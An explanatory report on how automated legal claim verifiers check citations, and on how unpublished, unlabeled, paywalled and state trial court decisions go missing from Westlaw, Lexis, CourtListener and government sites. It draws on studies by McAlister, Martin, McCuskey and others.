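# Unpublished and paywalled law as a gap in automated legal claim verification

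## What must a legal claim verifier find, and where is it kept?

A legal claim verifier is a system that takes a statement about the law, searches for evidence and judges whether it supports the statement. Recent verifiers combine a language model with a legal database. Demand for them comes largely from the courts' trouble with citations that language models invent. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers in a New York federal court filed a brief that relied on decisions no court had issued. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) counts more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, meaning citations to an authority that does not exist.

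A legal claim verifier needs narrower evidence than most factual claims require. Lawyers support a statement of law with primary authority, which is the law itself (a court decision, a statute or a regulation). An encyclopedia article or a law firm's blog may describe a rule correctly, but neither makes it the law. The verifier therefore has to find a particular document, and often a particular page of it, even when many websites agree on the rule.

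### The parts of a citation

For court decisions the search starts from the citation. American court filings follow a standard format, the Bluebook, and Liu and colleagues take this example apart:

*Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993)

The citation opens with the case name, which identifies the parties, here a Kansas family suing for malpractice and the doctor who delivered their twins. "997 F.2d 762" is the reporter citation. A reporter is a printed series of court decisions, and this decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the *Federal Reporter*, second series. The next number, 767, is the pincite, the exact page that the writer offers as support. The parenthesis gives the year and the court, which is the federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Some citations also state what happened to the case afterwards, for instance that a higher court reversed it.

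All these parts have to fit together. One language model in the study by Liu and colleagues produced "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", which looks impeccable. The volume and page are real, but the case that starts there is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

### What the verifier does with it

Suppose a brief states a rule of malpractice law and cites page 767 of *Aves* for it. The verifier first has to extract the citation from the surrounding prose, along with the proposition it supports and any words in quotation marks. Then it looks the citation up. Many tools do this through CourtListener, a free archive of court decisions that the non-profit Free Law Project runs. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API*, the service checks volume, reporter and first page against a database of about 18 million citations and returns a status code:

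- 200 means that the archive has a match. "576 U.S. 644" leads to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the same-sex marriage case.
- 300 means that it has several. "1 H. 150" fits one decision in an old Ohio reporter and another in the Hawaii Reports.
- 400 means that the text looks like a citation but the system has no such reporter, as with "33 Umbrella 422".
- 404 means that the citation has a valid form and the archive has no match.

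Most of the difficulty with missing law comes from the lookup's 404 code. The documentation illustrates the code with "1 U.S. 200", a citation that matches no decision, but a real decision produces the same code if the archive lacks its citation number. A 404 therefore shows only that the search did not find the citation, and calling it fabricated requires further evidence.

If the lookup succeeds, the verifier opens the text and compares it with the claim. Liu and colleagues sort the possible errors into five types: a citation that does not exist, a case name that belongs to a different citation, a wrong pincite, an altered quotation, and a real case that does not support the proposition. The verifier can catch the first two with a good index. It needs the full text to catch an altered quotation or an unsupported proposition, and it also needs the printed page breaks to check a pincite.

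In the last step, the verifier gives a verdict. Liu and colleagues' system keeps a running written record of every citation, quotation and holding in a passage, and marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending. It updates the record after every action, such as a database query or a web search, and stops after at most 30 steps. The "pending" label leaves room for the verifier to abstain by answering "cannot tell" instead of true or false.

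Simpler tools can produce false positives, meaning that they report real authorities as fabricated. LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025) describes a test of a commercial checker that compares citations with CourtListener. The reviewer, the lawyer and journalist Bob Ambrogi, added a few invented citations to an appellate brief he had once filed and uploaded it. The checker caught the invented citations, but it also marked as invalid several real cases that the brief cited only by their number in Westlaw, a subscription database. Both groups got the same "not found" message. Another real case failed because the brief had "U.S. Dep't of Justice" where CourtListener has "United States Department of Justice". The software scored the two names as 71.7% similar, below its 80% threshold. Ambrogi did not mind the false positives because he prefers a tool that errs on the side of caution.

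That view is sensible for a lawyer who will read the flags, but developers can also use a verdict as a reward, the score a language model is trained to increase. Nobody looks the case up by hand during training, so each false positive lowers the score of a true statement, and over many repetitions the model learns to avoid real law that the database lacks.

### Published, unpublished and unreported decisions

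Whether a database holds a decision depends a good deal on how useful the court thought the decision would be as precedent. A precedent is a decision that later courts follow when the same question comes up. Some precedents are binding. For example, federal trial courts in Kansas must follow the published decisions of the Tenth Circuit. Other decisions are only persuasive, so a judge may adopt their reasoning or ignore it.

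An "unpublished" decision is one that the court has not designated for the official reports, though it may well be online and even in a bound volume. Martin (2007) explains the term's origin in *Finding and Citing the “Unimportant” Decisions of the U.S. Courts of Appeals*. The federal government never printed the decisions of its appeals courts. A private company, West, printed them in the *Federal Reporter*, and judges withheld opinions they thought too unimportant to print. In the 1980s the research service Lexis began adding these withheld opinions to its database. West soon did the same in Westlaw, and in 2001 it began printing them in a series called the *Federal Appendix*. By Martin's count, 83.5% of the appeals courts' decisions on the merits in fiscal year 2007 were unpublished.

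An unreported ruling does not appear in any law report and often exists only in the case file. Most unreported rulings come from trial courts, which in the federal system are the district courts. Few district judges sort their opinions into published and unpublished. For most of the print era, the publisher selected a small number to print, and the rest stayed in the courthouse.

When people rely on a decision that its own court thought unimportant, it is often because no other decision is as close to the facts. Rule 32.1(a) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure protects this practice. A court may not prohibit or restrict the citation of federal decisions labeled "unpublished", "non-precedential" or similar if they were issued on or after January 1, 2007 (Fourth Circuit, *Rule 32.1. Citing Judicial Dispositions*, 2026). Before the rule, at least four of the thirteen federal appeals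 courts had severely restricted or discouraged such citations, and courts can still do so for decisions issued before 2007. The Fourth Circuit disfavors citing its own unpublished decisions from that period, but it accepts one that bears on a material issue if no published opinion would serve as well.

The rule does not turn these decisions into binding precedent. An unpublished order of the Tenth Circuit (2017) carries a typical notice saying that the order is not binding, except under the doctrines that hold parties to what a court has already decided between them, but that lawyers may cite it for its persuasive value. An unpublished decision can therefore give a verifier good support for the claim that a court has reasoned in a certain way, but only weak support for the claim that other courts must do the same.

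Under part (b) of the rule, a party who cites a decision that is not in a "publicly accessible electronic database" must file a copy with the brief. In its report proposing the rule, hosted on the federal judiciary's U.S. Courts website, the drafting committee gave Westlaw as its example of such a database. On that reading, a lawyer who cites a decision that only paying subscribers can open need not file a copy.

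### From the judge to the database

A federal decision enters the record when the judge or a member of the judge's staff files it in the court's electronic case system. The filing creates an entry on the docket, the court's list of every filing and order in the case. The public can access dockets and documents through PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records), which requires an account and charges by the page for most documents.

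When a document is filed, the system prompts the person filing it to indicate whether it is a "written opinion." The phrase comes from the E-Government Act of 2002, which made it a binding term of art, as Russell (2022), a Ninth Circuit librarian, taught in a government training session. Every federal court must have a website that gives access to the substance of all its written opinions, whether or not they will appear in the official reporter. Since April 2005, the opinions must also be text-searchable.

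The judiciary's guidance, as set out in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania's *Compliance with Website Requirements of the E-Government Act of 2002*, defines a written opinion as any document by a judge, acting as a judge, that "sets forth a reasoned explanation for a court's decision". Scheduling orders and extensions of time do not count. In the appeals courts, only documents that the court designates as opinions count. The judge who wrote the document decides whether it qualifies, separately from any decision about publication. An unpublished opinion can therefore be a written opinion, and should be one whenever it gives reasons.

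If the answer is yes, the document goes on PACER's Written Opinions Report, where account holders can read it without charge. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinions* page sends readers there. Other courts also use the Government Publishing Office's free site, now called govinfo, which collects opinions from the courts' filing systems every night, according to U.S. Courts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Written Opinions* page offers both routes. Joining govinfo was voluntary, however, and only a bare majority of the district courts were sending it any opinions when Martin (2017) examined it in *District Court Opinions that Remain Hidden Despite a Longstanding Congressional Mandate*.

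The databases that lawyers search depend on the same label. The two dominant subscription services, Westlaw (owned by Thomson Reuters) and Lexis (from LexisNexis), and free competitors such as Google Scholar collect district court opinions largely by running scripts over each court's Written Opinions Report. The scripts miss opinions that lack the label.

Martin's example is an ordinary Social Security case. On August 1, 2016, a magistrate judge in the Middle District of Florida reversed the government's refusal of disability benefits to a man named Ates and sent the case back for a new decision. The order ran to eight pages and gave reasons, so it met the definition, but it did not carry the label. Martin could not find it on Lexis, Westlaw or Google Scholar, although all three had a similar ruling that another magistrate judge of the same court had filed days earlier. Anyone who already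 knew of the case could retrieve the *Ates* order from the court's system, but a lawyer with a similar client, searching by subject, would not learn that it existed, even with a subscription to a legal database.

CourtListener draws on a wider mix of sources. It includes Harvard's law library's scans of its printed reporters, and its software collects new decisions from court websites. Dockets and filings are in a separate collection, the RECAP Archive, which grows when PACER users share what they have bought, when lawyers forward their email notices from the courts, and when clients pay Free Law Project to gather records. Free Law Project puts its coverage, the share of existing authorities that a collection holds, at more than 99.9% of all published precedential case law in the United States. That figure is the organisation's own, and it excludes unpublished decisions and most of what trial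 courts produce. Free Law Project's *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?* says that no system has every decision, and that nobody quite knows what "every decision" would mean. Lexis, for instance, includes thousands of federal orders that Westlaw leaves out, and CourtListener falls somewhere between the two.

### Three ways to come up short

The *Ates* order was a document gap in all three services that Martin searched. None of them held the order, so no rewording of the query would have found it.

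With an identifier gap, the collection holds the decision but not under the number the claim uses. Martin shows how easily this happens with *DESA IP v. EML Technologies*, an unpublished patent decision of January 2007. A lawyer can cite the same paragraph on expert testimony in four ways: pages 936 and 937 of a *Federal Appendix* volume, "2007 U.S. App. LEXIS 256, at \*12", "2007 WL 79066, at \*4", or page 8 of the PDF on the court's website. A database that has only the court's PDF will find no match for the Westlaw number, though a search by party name would find the case. CourtListener has a gap of this kind for recent years, because the Harvard scans end in 2018 and many later decisions received their citation numbers from commercial publishers. Free Law Project is now scanning the books printed since then, as Palin (2026) announced in April in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's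 Case Law*.

A bare 404 does not show whether the archive lacks the decision (a document gap) or holds it but cannot match the citation to it (an identifier gap). When Liu and colleagues assembled their test briefs, the lookup failed for 2,854 of 27,949 distinct citations, and most of the failures were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. The archive may still have held some of those decisions.

The remaining problem is that a lookup can succeed but return a record with no usable text or no page numbers. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 19.9% of the opinions the systems retrieved had this problem. Public copies often lack the official page breaks, which come from the commercial publishers' printed volumes. With such a copy of *Aves v. Shah*, a verifier could confirm that the case exists, read the whole opinion and find a passage that supports the brief, but could not tell whether that passage is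 on page 767.

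## How many federal appeals decisions are missing from legal databases?

The federal appeals courts leave most of their decisions unpublished. In the year to September 30, 2025, the twelve regional circuit courts decided 24,318 cases on the merits, and 85.9% of those decisions were unpublished, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*. The share ranged from 61.9% in the First Circuit, which covers most of New England and Puerto Rico, to 92.2% in the Ninth, which covers the western states. The national share was about 68% in 1990, based on counts in U.S. Courts' *Table 2.5*.

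The main commercial databases lacked about 27% of some 34,000 federal appeals merits decisions from a single twelve-month period, according to law professor Merritt McAlister's count in *Missing Decisions* (2021). Few lawyers had worried about such gaps, because they assumed that Westlaw and Lexis carried unpublished decisions too. The companies believed this themselves. In 2019, a Lexis representative told a professor of legal research at the University of Florida that she should expect to find every appeals court opinion online, "including published and unpublished opinions".

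### A ruling for a prisoner

One of the missing decisions is *Jones v. Gelb*. Antonio Jones, a prisoner, alleged that a corrections officer pepper-sprayed him several times while he sat on the ground in full arm and leg restraints, shortly after knee surgery, and told him to "die quick". The trial court ruled for the officer without a trial. On March 23, 2017, the First Circuit vacated that part of the ruling.

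The judges had watched a video of the incident, but it was too poor to confirm or refute Jones's account. They reasoned that a jury that believed him might find he was physically unable to stand up as ordered. Pepper spray could not then have made him obey, so the jury could infer that the officer meant to hurt him. Jones had no serious injury, but that did not matter because the test is whether the officer used force in good faith to restore discipline or maliciously to cause harm. The judges also refused, at that stage, to give the officer qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

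The ruling is more than 1,000 words long and relies on decisions from four other circuits, which suggests that the First Circuit had little case law of its own on the point. It was on PACER, but the subscription services Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law all lacked it. Two years later the First Circuit rejected pepper-spray claims by two other prisoners. McAlister objects that nobody could find the one ruling in a prisoner's favor by searching for "pepper spray", though she does not argue that either later case was wrongly decided.

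She also calls *Jones* "the law in the First Circuit", which overstates its authority, since that court's rules give such rulings only persuasive value. Persuasive rulings still matter, though, because a plaintiff can defeat qualified immunity by pointing to a consensus among them, and a ruling that nobody can find can't contribute to that consensus.

An automated verifier would have had as much trouble finding *Jones v. Gelb* as a lawyer. The citation, "*Jones v. Gelb*, No. 15-1680 (1st Cir. Mar. 23, 2017)", has a docket number where the volume and page would normally go, so a reporter lookup has nothing to match. *Jones* is now easy to find on the open web, but only because McAlister reprinted its main passage.

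### Counting the gap

McAlister had no master list of appeals decisions to check against the databases, so she compared totals. Each year the courts' administrative office reports each circuit's "merits terminations", the number of cases it ended on the merits rather than on procedural grounds such as a missed deadline. She used the figures that count a group of consolidated appeals once. Then she searched each database, without keywords, for everything from a circuit between the same dates and recorded the number of results.

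For the year to September 30, 2017, the courts reported 34,045 merits terminations. Lexis returned 24,826 results, Bloomberg Law 24,716 and Westlaw 24,446. The government's free site, govinfo, returned 17,297. The circuits differed widely:

| Circuit | Merits terminations reported | Westlaw results | Lexis results | Lexis results as share of reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.C. | 481 | 526 | 917 | 191% |
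| Fourth | 3,397 | 3,303 | 3,260 | 96% |
| Tenth | 1,297 | 1,207 | 1,182 | 91% |
| Eighth | 2,472 | 1,304 | 1,824 | 74% |
| Ninth | 7,456 | 5,219 | 5,093 | 68% |
| First | 904 | 507 | 493 | 55% |
| Sixth | 3,616 | 1,853 | 1,957 | 54% |
| All twelve | 34,045 | 24,446 | 24,826 | 73% |

McAlister lists the Third Circuit among the three worst circuits, saying that barely half of its decisions are available, but her own table shows about 71% of them in Lexis.

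The D.C. Circuit's coverage is overstated at 191% because the court posts all its judgments on its website, including procedural ones, and the databases pick up many documents that the official count leaves out. Results for the other circuits also contain some procedural orders and duplicates, so McAlister describes her percentages as the "maximum possible" coverage. The true gap in 2017 was probably larger than 27%.

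The following year, Lexis's national total was misleading because it hid shortfalls in most circuits. Lexis returned 33,528 results for 31,408 merits terminations, but the surplus came from four circuits, mainly the Ninth, where it had 11,546 results for 7,386 decisions. In the other eight circuits, Lexis fell short by a total of 3,655. For the First Circuit, it had only 334 results for 760 decisions. Westlaw's total hardly changed from the year before.

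Coverage in the three commercial databases was close to 90% in 2008 and then mostly got worse. In some years, as many as 40% of merits terminations were missing.

### Opinions and judgments

The First Circuit's rules largely explain its gap. They let a panel of judges dispose of a case by order or memorandum, on the grounds that the court has too many filings to issue an opinion in each one. The court posts its opinions on its free website but files the other rulings on PACER as "judgments", where a reader pays ten cents a page and cannot search the text. The database companies collect mostly what the courts provide for free, and they do not routinely pay PACER's fees. A panel that decides a case by judgment therefore usually keeps it out of the databases, whether or not the judges realise this. The federal "written opinion" label does not help, since the court has not designated these rulings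 as opinions.

McAlister and a research assistant tested this explanation on a year of First Circuit judgments. They used PACER to list the judgments and identified 871 as merits rulings, about 96% of the number the court had reported. All three databases held every one of the 361 rulings that had an opinion on the court's website, but only 45 of the other 510 were in all three. The PACER fees totaled about $81.60, a small sum, though the First Circuit is one of the less busy circuits.

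That is strong evidence for the First Circuit. The same cause is plausible for the other circuits, but McAlister did not trace their decisions one by one and does not explain why the circuits differ.

Databases sometimes add missing decisions later. In *Bey v. Schwartz* (2012), the Seventh Circuit revived a prisoner's claim that Illinois had held him longer than his sentence allowed. Federal trial judges in southern Illinois cited the order at least seven times, often without a Westlaw number because it had none. Westlaw added the order only around 2020, presumably because a customer asked. A verifier that relied on Westlaw could have given different results for the same citation a year or so apart.

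### Whose cases, and how much reasoning

"Merits terminations" include ordinary appeals, which the losing party has a right to bring, and "original proceedings", such as a prisoner's request for permission to file a second habeas petition (a challenge to the legality of his detention). A one-line denial of such a request would seldom support a statement of law. The courts decided about 6,000 original proceedings on the merits in 2017. In the D.C. Circuit, they made up 36 of 584 merits terminations in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-5*.

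The 2017 total also included 2,803 decisions issued without reasons and 2,661 appeals from government agencies, among them the immigration cases. None of these three groups alone is large enough to explain a gap of nearly 10,000. Their sum is large enough, although the groups overlap, and McAlister concedes that together they might account for everything missing. Comparing totals cannot settle whether they do, because it does not show which documents are missing.

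Excluding original proceedings, her First Circuit sample contained 625 ordinary appeals, and 253 of them (40.5%) were in none of the three databases. She read all 253 and found that almost all gave some explanation and about four in five cited at least one earlier case. The rulings were short, with a median of 140 words, though 79 had 250 words or more and the longest had 1,950. In 28 rulings, the court noted that the defendant's lawyer had filed a brief seeking to withdraw because the lawyer saw no arguable ground for appeal.

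Leaving out those 28 and the rulings without case citations, McAlister estimates that about 70% of the sample has some value as precedent. That seems generous, because nine in ten rulings simply affirmed the decision below, and 140 words leave little room to explain why. Most of these rulings would help a verifier only with a narrow claim, such as that the First Circuit upheld a particular criminal sentence. But in 25 cases the court vacated the decision below or sent the case back, and a ruling like *Jones* could support a general statement of law.

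According to U.S. Courts, in 2025 the circuits classed all but 1,157 of their 20,885 unpublished decisions as reasoned, and 995 of the exceptions came from the Eighth Circuit. These figures are not much help here, because the courts classify their own decisions and McAlister doubts that they apply the standard strictly.

The missing First Circuit rulings disproportionately involved people with little power. Almost half of the appellants had no lawyer, compared with about 32% in all the cases the circuit closed that year. Two-thirds of the appeals were criminal, compared with about 32% of the appeals the circuit decided on the merits. None of the 253 cases seems to have reached oral argument.

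A later study, *Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister 2023), found the same pattern across the country. It examined more than 11,000 hand-coded decisions from all twelve circuits over six months and found that more than 5,000 reasoned decisions were missing from the commercial database McAlister used. About 85% of the missing decisions involved marginalized litigants, among whom she counts prisoners, criminal defendants and immigrants without lawful or permanent status.

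This is better evidence than the 2021 totals because it concerns decisions that gave reasons. At the same rate, more than 10,000 such decisions would be missing over a full year, so the earlier shortfall cannot have consisted mainly of one-line orders. Neither study measures the databases' current holdings, and the jump at Lexis in 2018 shows that holdings can change quickly.

### Immigration and patent appeals

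Kagan, Gill and Marouf (2018), in *Invisible Adjudication in the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, were the first to come across the gap, while studying how the circuits handle immigrants' appeals in deportation cases. They took their cases from PACER because they also wanted appeals that ended on procedural grounds. When they looked up the cases decided on substantive grounds, they found almost none on Westlaw. Lexis had more but still lacked nearly half of those from the Ninth Circuit, which hears the most immigration cases.

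PACER had also locked many decisions so that only the parties could open them. Researchers could see that the court had ruled but not what it had said. A verifier could likewise confirm that a case exists but would have no basis for judging a claim about its content.

Kagan and colleagues reasonably warned against generalizing from immigration to other areas of law, but the gap does extend further, since only four of the 253 missing First Circuit rulings were immigration appeals. Gabriel Chin, who reviewed their study for the online journal Jotwell in 2017, had noticed similar omissions while teaching a clinic on federal criminal appeals. He pointed out that the gap favors the Justice Department, which is a party to these cases and has every decision in its own files, while a lawyer for an immigrant or a criminal defendant sees only some of the decisions.

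The 2021 study left out the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals from the whole country, because that court reports its figures in a different format. Rantanen's *Missing Decisions and the United States Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit* (2022) covered that court and avoided the weakness of summary tables by going through the dockets. Of 1,636 appeals filed in 2015, 497 (31%) had no final document on the court's website.

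That is close to the 27% for the other circuits, but the missing cases were very different. Appellants voluntarily withdrew 303 of the 497 appeals and failed to pursue another 72. The court had decided only 16 on the merits, or about 1% of all the appeals filed. Rantanen concluded that the Federal Circuit does a good job of posting its merits decisions.

His result shows that courts differ and that a percentage of missing decisions means little unless someone has checked the underlying dockets. It does not cast doubt on the figures for the other circuits, because McAlister had already excluded procedural endings from her official totals.

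Coverage of the Federal Circuit was good, but some important decisions were missing. One missing order, *Arunachalam v. SAP America* (2016), barred a patent owner from suing on further claims in her patents because they shared a flaw that had already defeated other claims. The website also had almost no dismissals for lack of jurisdiction. A verifier would therefore find plenty of material on whether a patent is valid but much less on when the Federal Circuit will hear an appeal.

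### Should courts post everything?

McAlister wants the appeals courts to post every final decision by a judge on a free website, unless it is under seal. They could leave out dismissals by the clerk's office, which mostly record that a party abandoned the appeal or missed a deadline. The Judicial Conference, the policy-making body of the federal courts, could bring this about by rewriting its guidance on written opinions. If it does not, she thinks Congress should legislate. Rantanen supports the proposal and would extend it to the Federal Circuit's contested dismissals and transfers.

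In his Jotwell review, Chin instead put the responsibility on Lexis and Westlaw, which he thought should include every appellate ruling. McAlister would welcome that but doubts the market will make it happen. Prisoners, public defenders and academics most need the missing rulings but pay little or nothing for access, while the large law firms that pay the most rarely look for those rulings.

One objection is that including so many trivial rulings would make the useful ones harder to find. McAlister replies that search software can sort them, and that the courts' own sorting missed *Jones*. Another objection is that an affirmance only repeats what the trial court said. Often it does, but an appeals court may affirm for different reasons, and a lawyer who can read only the trial court's opinion may attribute to the appeals court reasoning that it declined to adopt.

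Judges sometimes have good reasons to keep a ruling obscure. Three judges may agree on who should win but not on why, and an obscure ruling lets them decide one case fairly without making law for later ones. They may be less willing to do so if every ruling goes online. McAlister has some sympathy for this concern, but she replies that posting a result doesn't oblige judges to explain it, and that the next person in the same position should be able to ask for the same treatment. The second point is strong, but such requests are exactly what a cautious panel would fear.

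Cost and privacy are lesser obstacles. PACER brought in more than $146 million in the 2016 fiscal year. Making all of PACER free would expose sensitive details in the parties' filings, but McAlister proposes free access only to judges' decisions, from which the courts already remove such details.

Free posting would help verifiers mainly with new decisions, which the databases would collect from the court websites as they do now. Older decisions would stay on PACER until somebody paid to retrieve them. McAlister urges the database companies to add missing decisions dating back at least to January 1, 2007, the cut-off date in Rule 32.1.

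## How much trial-court law is never searchable?

Trial courts decide far more cases than appeals courts do and explain a much smaller share of their decisions. The federal district courts received 339,731 filings in fiscal year 2023, compared with 39,987 in the federal appeals courts, according to Currier Stoffel's *The Roberts Court and the District Court* (2025). State courts handle more than 95% of all American cases, according to Court News Ohio's *State Courts Top List of Trusted Government Institutions, Poll Finds*.

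Nobody seems to have counted how many trial rulings are missing from the legal databases. For federal courts, two studies of particular districts and case types put the missing share of reasoned rulings at around a third, slightly more than the 27% McAlister found for appeals. No comparable figure exists for state courts, where the gap is almost certainly much larger.

### Most rulings come without reasons

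Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker's *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine* (2007) recorded every action that judges took in a thousand federal cases from four jurisdictions. Only 3% of the orders were fully reasoned. Many of the others dealt with scheduling and similar matters, but even among orders that applied the law to the facts, only 17% were fully reasoned. A better database would not supply the missing reasoning, because a one-line denial does not show which rule the judge applied.

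Judges also explain some kinds of ruling much more often than others. Hoffman and colleagues estimated that a judge is three times as likely to write an opinion on a motion for summary judgment, which asks the court to decide the case without a trial, as on a discovery motion, which concerns the evidence one side must hand over to the other. Judges wrote more in commercial cases and in cases later appealed, and less in prisoner and personal injury cases. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that trial judges write to protect themselves from reversal, which is consistent with the data but not proven by them.

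### The same lawsuits in three collections

Legal scholars often compare published trial opinions to the tip of an iceberg. In *Mapping the Iceberg*, Boyd, Kim and Schlanger (2020) examined a data set of lawsuits by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. They looked at this litigation first through published opinions alone, then through everything on Westlaw or Lexis, and finally through PACER dockets, which list motions and orders whether or not a judge wrote an opinion.

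The three sources differed vastly in how many cases and motions they included. The choice of source could also change research findings, such as how often each side won and whether judges ruled differently depending on the appointing president's party. Boyd and colleagues conclude that an accurate account of district court litigation often requires docket sheets. Their cases all involved one government agency, so the exact proportions may not apply to disputes between private parties.

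Only a very small share of federal district court opinions are published. Martin counted 2,816 decisions from 2016 in the *Federal Supplement*, West's main printed series for the district courts. Govinfo held 115,503 district court opinions from the same year, even though many courts were missing from its collection.

Reinert (2019), in *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions*, studied rulings on motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim, in which the defendant argues that the plaintiff would have no legal remedy even if every allegation were true. These rulings are therefore mostly about law, which makes them useful to a verifier. Reinert found that Westlaw and Lexis overrepresent certain kinds of decision, and that the excess comes from particular districts and types of case. He adds that this imbalance may affect the law, because lawyers and judges build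 their arguments from the rulings they can find.

### Opinions that stayed on the docket

Elizabeth McCuskey's *Submerged Precedent* (2016) studies reasoned opinions that researchers can find only by going through the docket. Her examples come from disputes over whether a case belongs in state or federal court. A defendant sued in state court can move the case to federal court if it raises a federal question, and a federal judge who thinks it does not belong there sends it back ("remands" it). McCuskey chose cases in which the plaintiff sued under state law but the claim depended on a federal issue. The Supreme Court had tried to clarify the test for such cases in *Grable & Sons v. Darue* (2005). In an earlier article, *Clarity and Clarification*, McCuskey had asked whether the new test made trial courts' decisions easier to predict.

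The topic suits a study of trial courts because parties generally cannot appeal these remands, so those courts have few appellate decisions to follow. McCuskey collected the rulings from the dockets of the federal districts of eastern Virginia and northern Illinois for 2002 to 2008.

According to Brooke Coleman's Jotwell review of the study, about 56% of the remand decisions gave reasons. Coleman writes that 39% of those reasoned decisions were on Westlaw and 17% were submerged, but these figures add up to 56%, so they must be shares of all the remand decisions. About 30% of the reasoned decisions would then be submerged, which matches the figure Martin gives for the same study.

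Judges also remanded the submerged cases more often. In a second review for Jotwell, Lumen Mulligan reports that judges remanded 62% of the cases visible in the usual databases but 76% of the cases on the dockets. Orders without reasons seem to account for part of that difference, because the remand rate for reasoned decisions would have been only about 74% even if judges had remanded in every submerged opinion.

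The contrast was sharper in disputes over employee benefit plans under ERISA, a federal statute. Judges remanded 47% of the cases with opinions on Westlaw and all of those with submerged opinions, for a combined rate of 64%. A verifier that could search only Westlaw would therefore reject the true statement that judges in these two districts remanded most such cases.

It is less clear that the submerged opinions contain different law. McCuskey compared their reasoning with that of the visible opinions but could not draw a strong conclusion from what she acknowledges is a small data set. If the reasoning is much the same, a database user would learn the right rule but misjudge how often it favors each side.

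Mulligan has doubts about generalizing from the study. Both districts are urban and populous, and judges may write differently when nobody can appeal. He also points out that one more trial ruling adds little on subjects where appeals courts have already issued thousands of decisions, such as when a court must exclude illegally obtained evidence. That seems right for claims about general rules, but not for claims about what a particular trial court does.

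### How judges apply the "written opinion" label

The *Ates* order on disability benefits went missing because nobody at the court had labeled it a written opinion. Martin shows how common such omissions were by comparing the number of labeled opinions in each of the 94 district courts with the civil cases that court closed in 2016. The ratio ranged from 4.21 opinions per case in the Eastern District of California to 0.03 in the Southern District of Iowa, with a median of 0.69.

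Because courts hear different mixes of cases, Martin then looked only at Social Security appeals, which follow a standard procedure and raise similar issues everywhere. A contested appeal should produce at least one reasoned ruling. He estimated that 637 appeals in 2016 should have produced one in the Middle District of Florida, where *Ates* arose. Only 463 cases had any document with the label, and in 63 of those the document was a clerk's form recording the judgment. He concludes that at least a third of the district's written opinions in these cases lacked the label.

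The results depended heavily on the judge. Anthony Porcelli, the judge in *Ates*, decided 51 of the closed cases on the merits, but only six of them appeared in the court's Written Opinions Report. Several magistrate judges in the same court's Fort Myers and Jacksonville divisions labeled their opinions meticulously, even when handling cases for another division.

Other districts had their own habits:

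- The Middle District of Alabama closed 87 Social Security cases, and all but six had a labeled opinion. The six had ended without a contested decision, for example because the government agreed to reconsider.
- The Southern District of Iowa closed 102 cases, of which six had a labeled opinion. One ruling without the label was a 26-page opinion reversing a refusal of benefits. Another five, all by the same senior judge, were in the printed *Federal Supplement* but not in the free government collection.
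- The Eastern District of California labeled nearly everything, including extensions of time, which produced 1,985 "opinions" in 435 cases.

California's habit is the least harmful for a verifier, because software can filter out routine orders but cannot recover an opinion it never received.

In most cases, someone who knows about an unlabeled ruling can still buy it on PACER. In Social Security cases and various immigration cases, however, a privacy rule blocks remote access to most documents but exempts the court's own rulings. If staff do not label a ruling as one, the system blocks all public access to it. Martin found 13 such documents in the Florida district's 2016 cases. All were magistrate judges' reports recommending a decision to a district judge, and they were inaccessible even where the district judge had adopted the report in full.

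Martin estimates that more than 130,000 civil opinions a year are hidden nationwide. He assumes that every district should average at least one opinion per closed civil case, then adds up the shortfall in the two-thirds of districts below that level. The estimate depends almost entirely on this assumption, which he calls conservative even though many civil cases settle before a judge has explained anything. The ratio in a district with careful labeling, such as the Middle District of Alabama, would have been a better benchmark. His evidence that many opinions are missing is much stronger than his national estimate.

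He blames a lack of supervision. Nobody audits the labeling, and the standard handbooks for chief judges and trial judges did not mention the requirement. He mainly proposes reversing the default, so that the filing system treats whatever a judge writes as an opinion unless the person filing it marks it as routine. That would take little effort and would probably do more good than further reminders.

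Courts can also hide rulings by sealing them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, cites research that found motions to seal records in more than 30,000 federal district court cases over five years. Not all of these motions hid rulings, because judges refuse some of them and many concern only the parties' exhibits.

### State trial courts

State trial judges decide most of the country's divorces, evictions, contract disputes and criminal cases, often without writing anything a database could use. A judge may rule from the bench at the end of a hearing. The written order then grants the motion "for the reasons stated on the record", and those reasons exist only in a recording, or in a transcript if someone pays for one. In other cases, the judge signs a form or a proposed order that the winning lawyer drafted.

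Even when a written ruling exists, the local record system may keep it from being found. The National Center for State Courts (2024) lists the statewide portals for trial court records and describes their limits. In Minnesota, the public may not be able to see a criminal case until it is over, and Alaska removes cases from its online index if they end in acquittal or dismissal. A verifier that searched the Alaska index afterward might find no record of the case.

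The number of portals is a poor guide to how much law is online, because a portal may show only the list of filings. Bellingcat's *US court case databases*, a guide for investigators, lists no statewide database for five of the eleven states alphabetically from Louisiana to Nevada: Louisiana, Massachusetts, Michigan, Montana and Nevada. Maine and Maryland have statewide searches that do not provide the documents. Missouri provides documents, but most from before 2023 are not available electronically. Nebraska charges $15 a search.

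Under Nevada's county-level system, 15 of the 17 district courts, the state's main trial courts, offered no case information online, and only one let the public view documents, according to a study described in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Most Nevada District Courts don’t offer case information online, study says*. The study, which the newspaper co-sponsored, attributed this to a lack of money and staff time.

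Some states are expanding remote access to court records. The Wyoming Legislature's *Multistate Survey of Remote Public Access Models to Court Records* (2026) reports that Missouri makes all its publicly accessible documents available remotely. A 2026 Utah law will require free remote access to all public court records through a statewide portal from January 1, 2027. The survey calls the Utah law a stark departure from the other states it examined, where court rules tend to permit remote access rather than require it.

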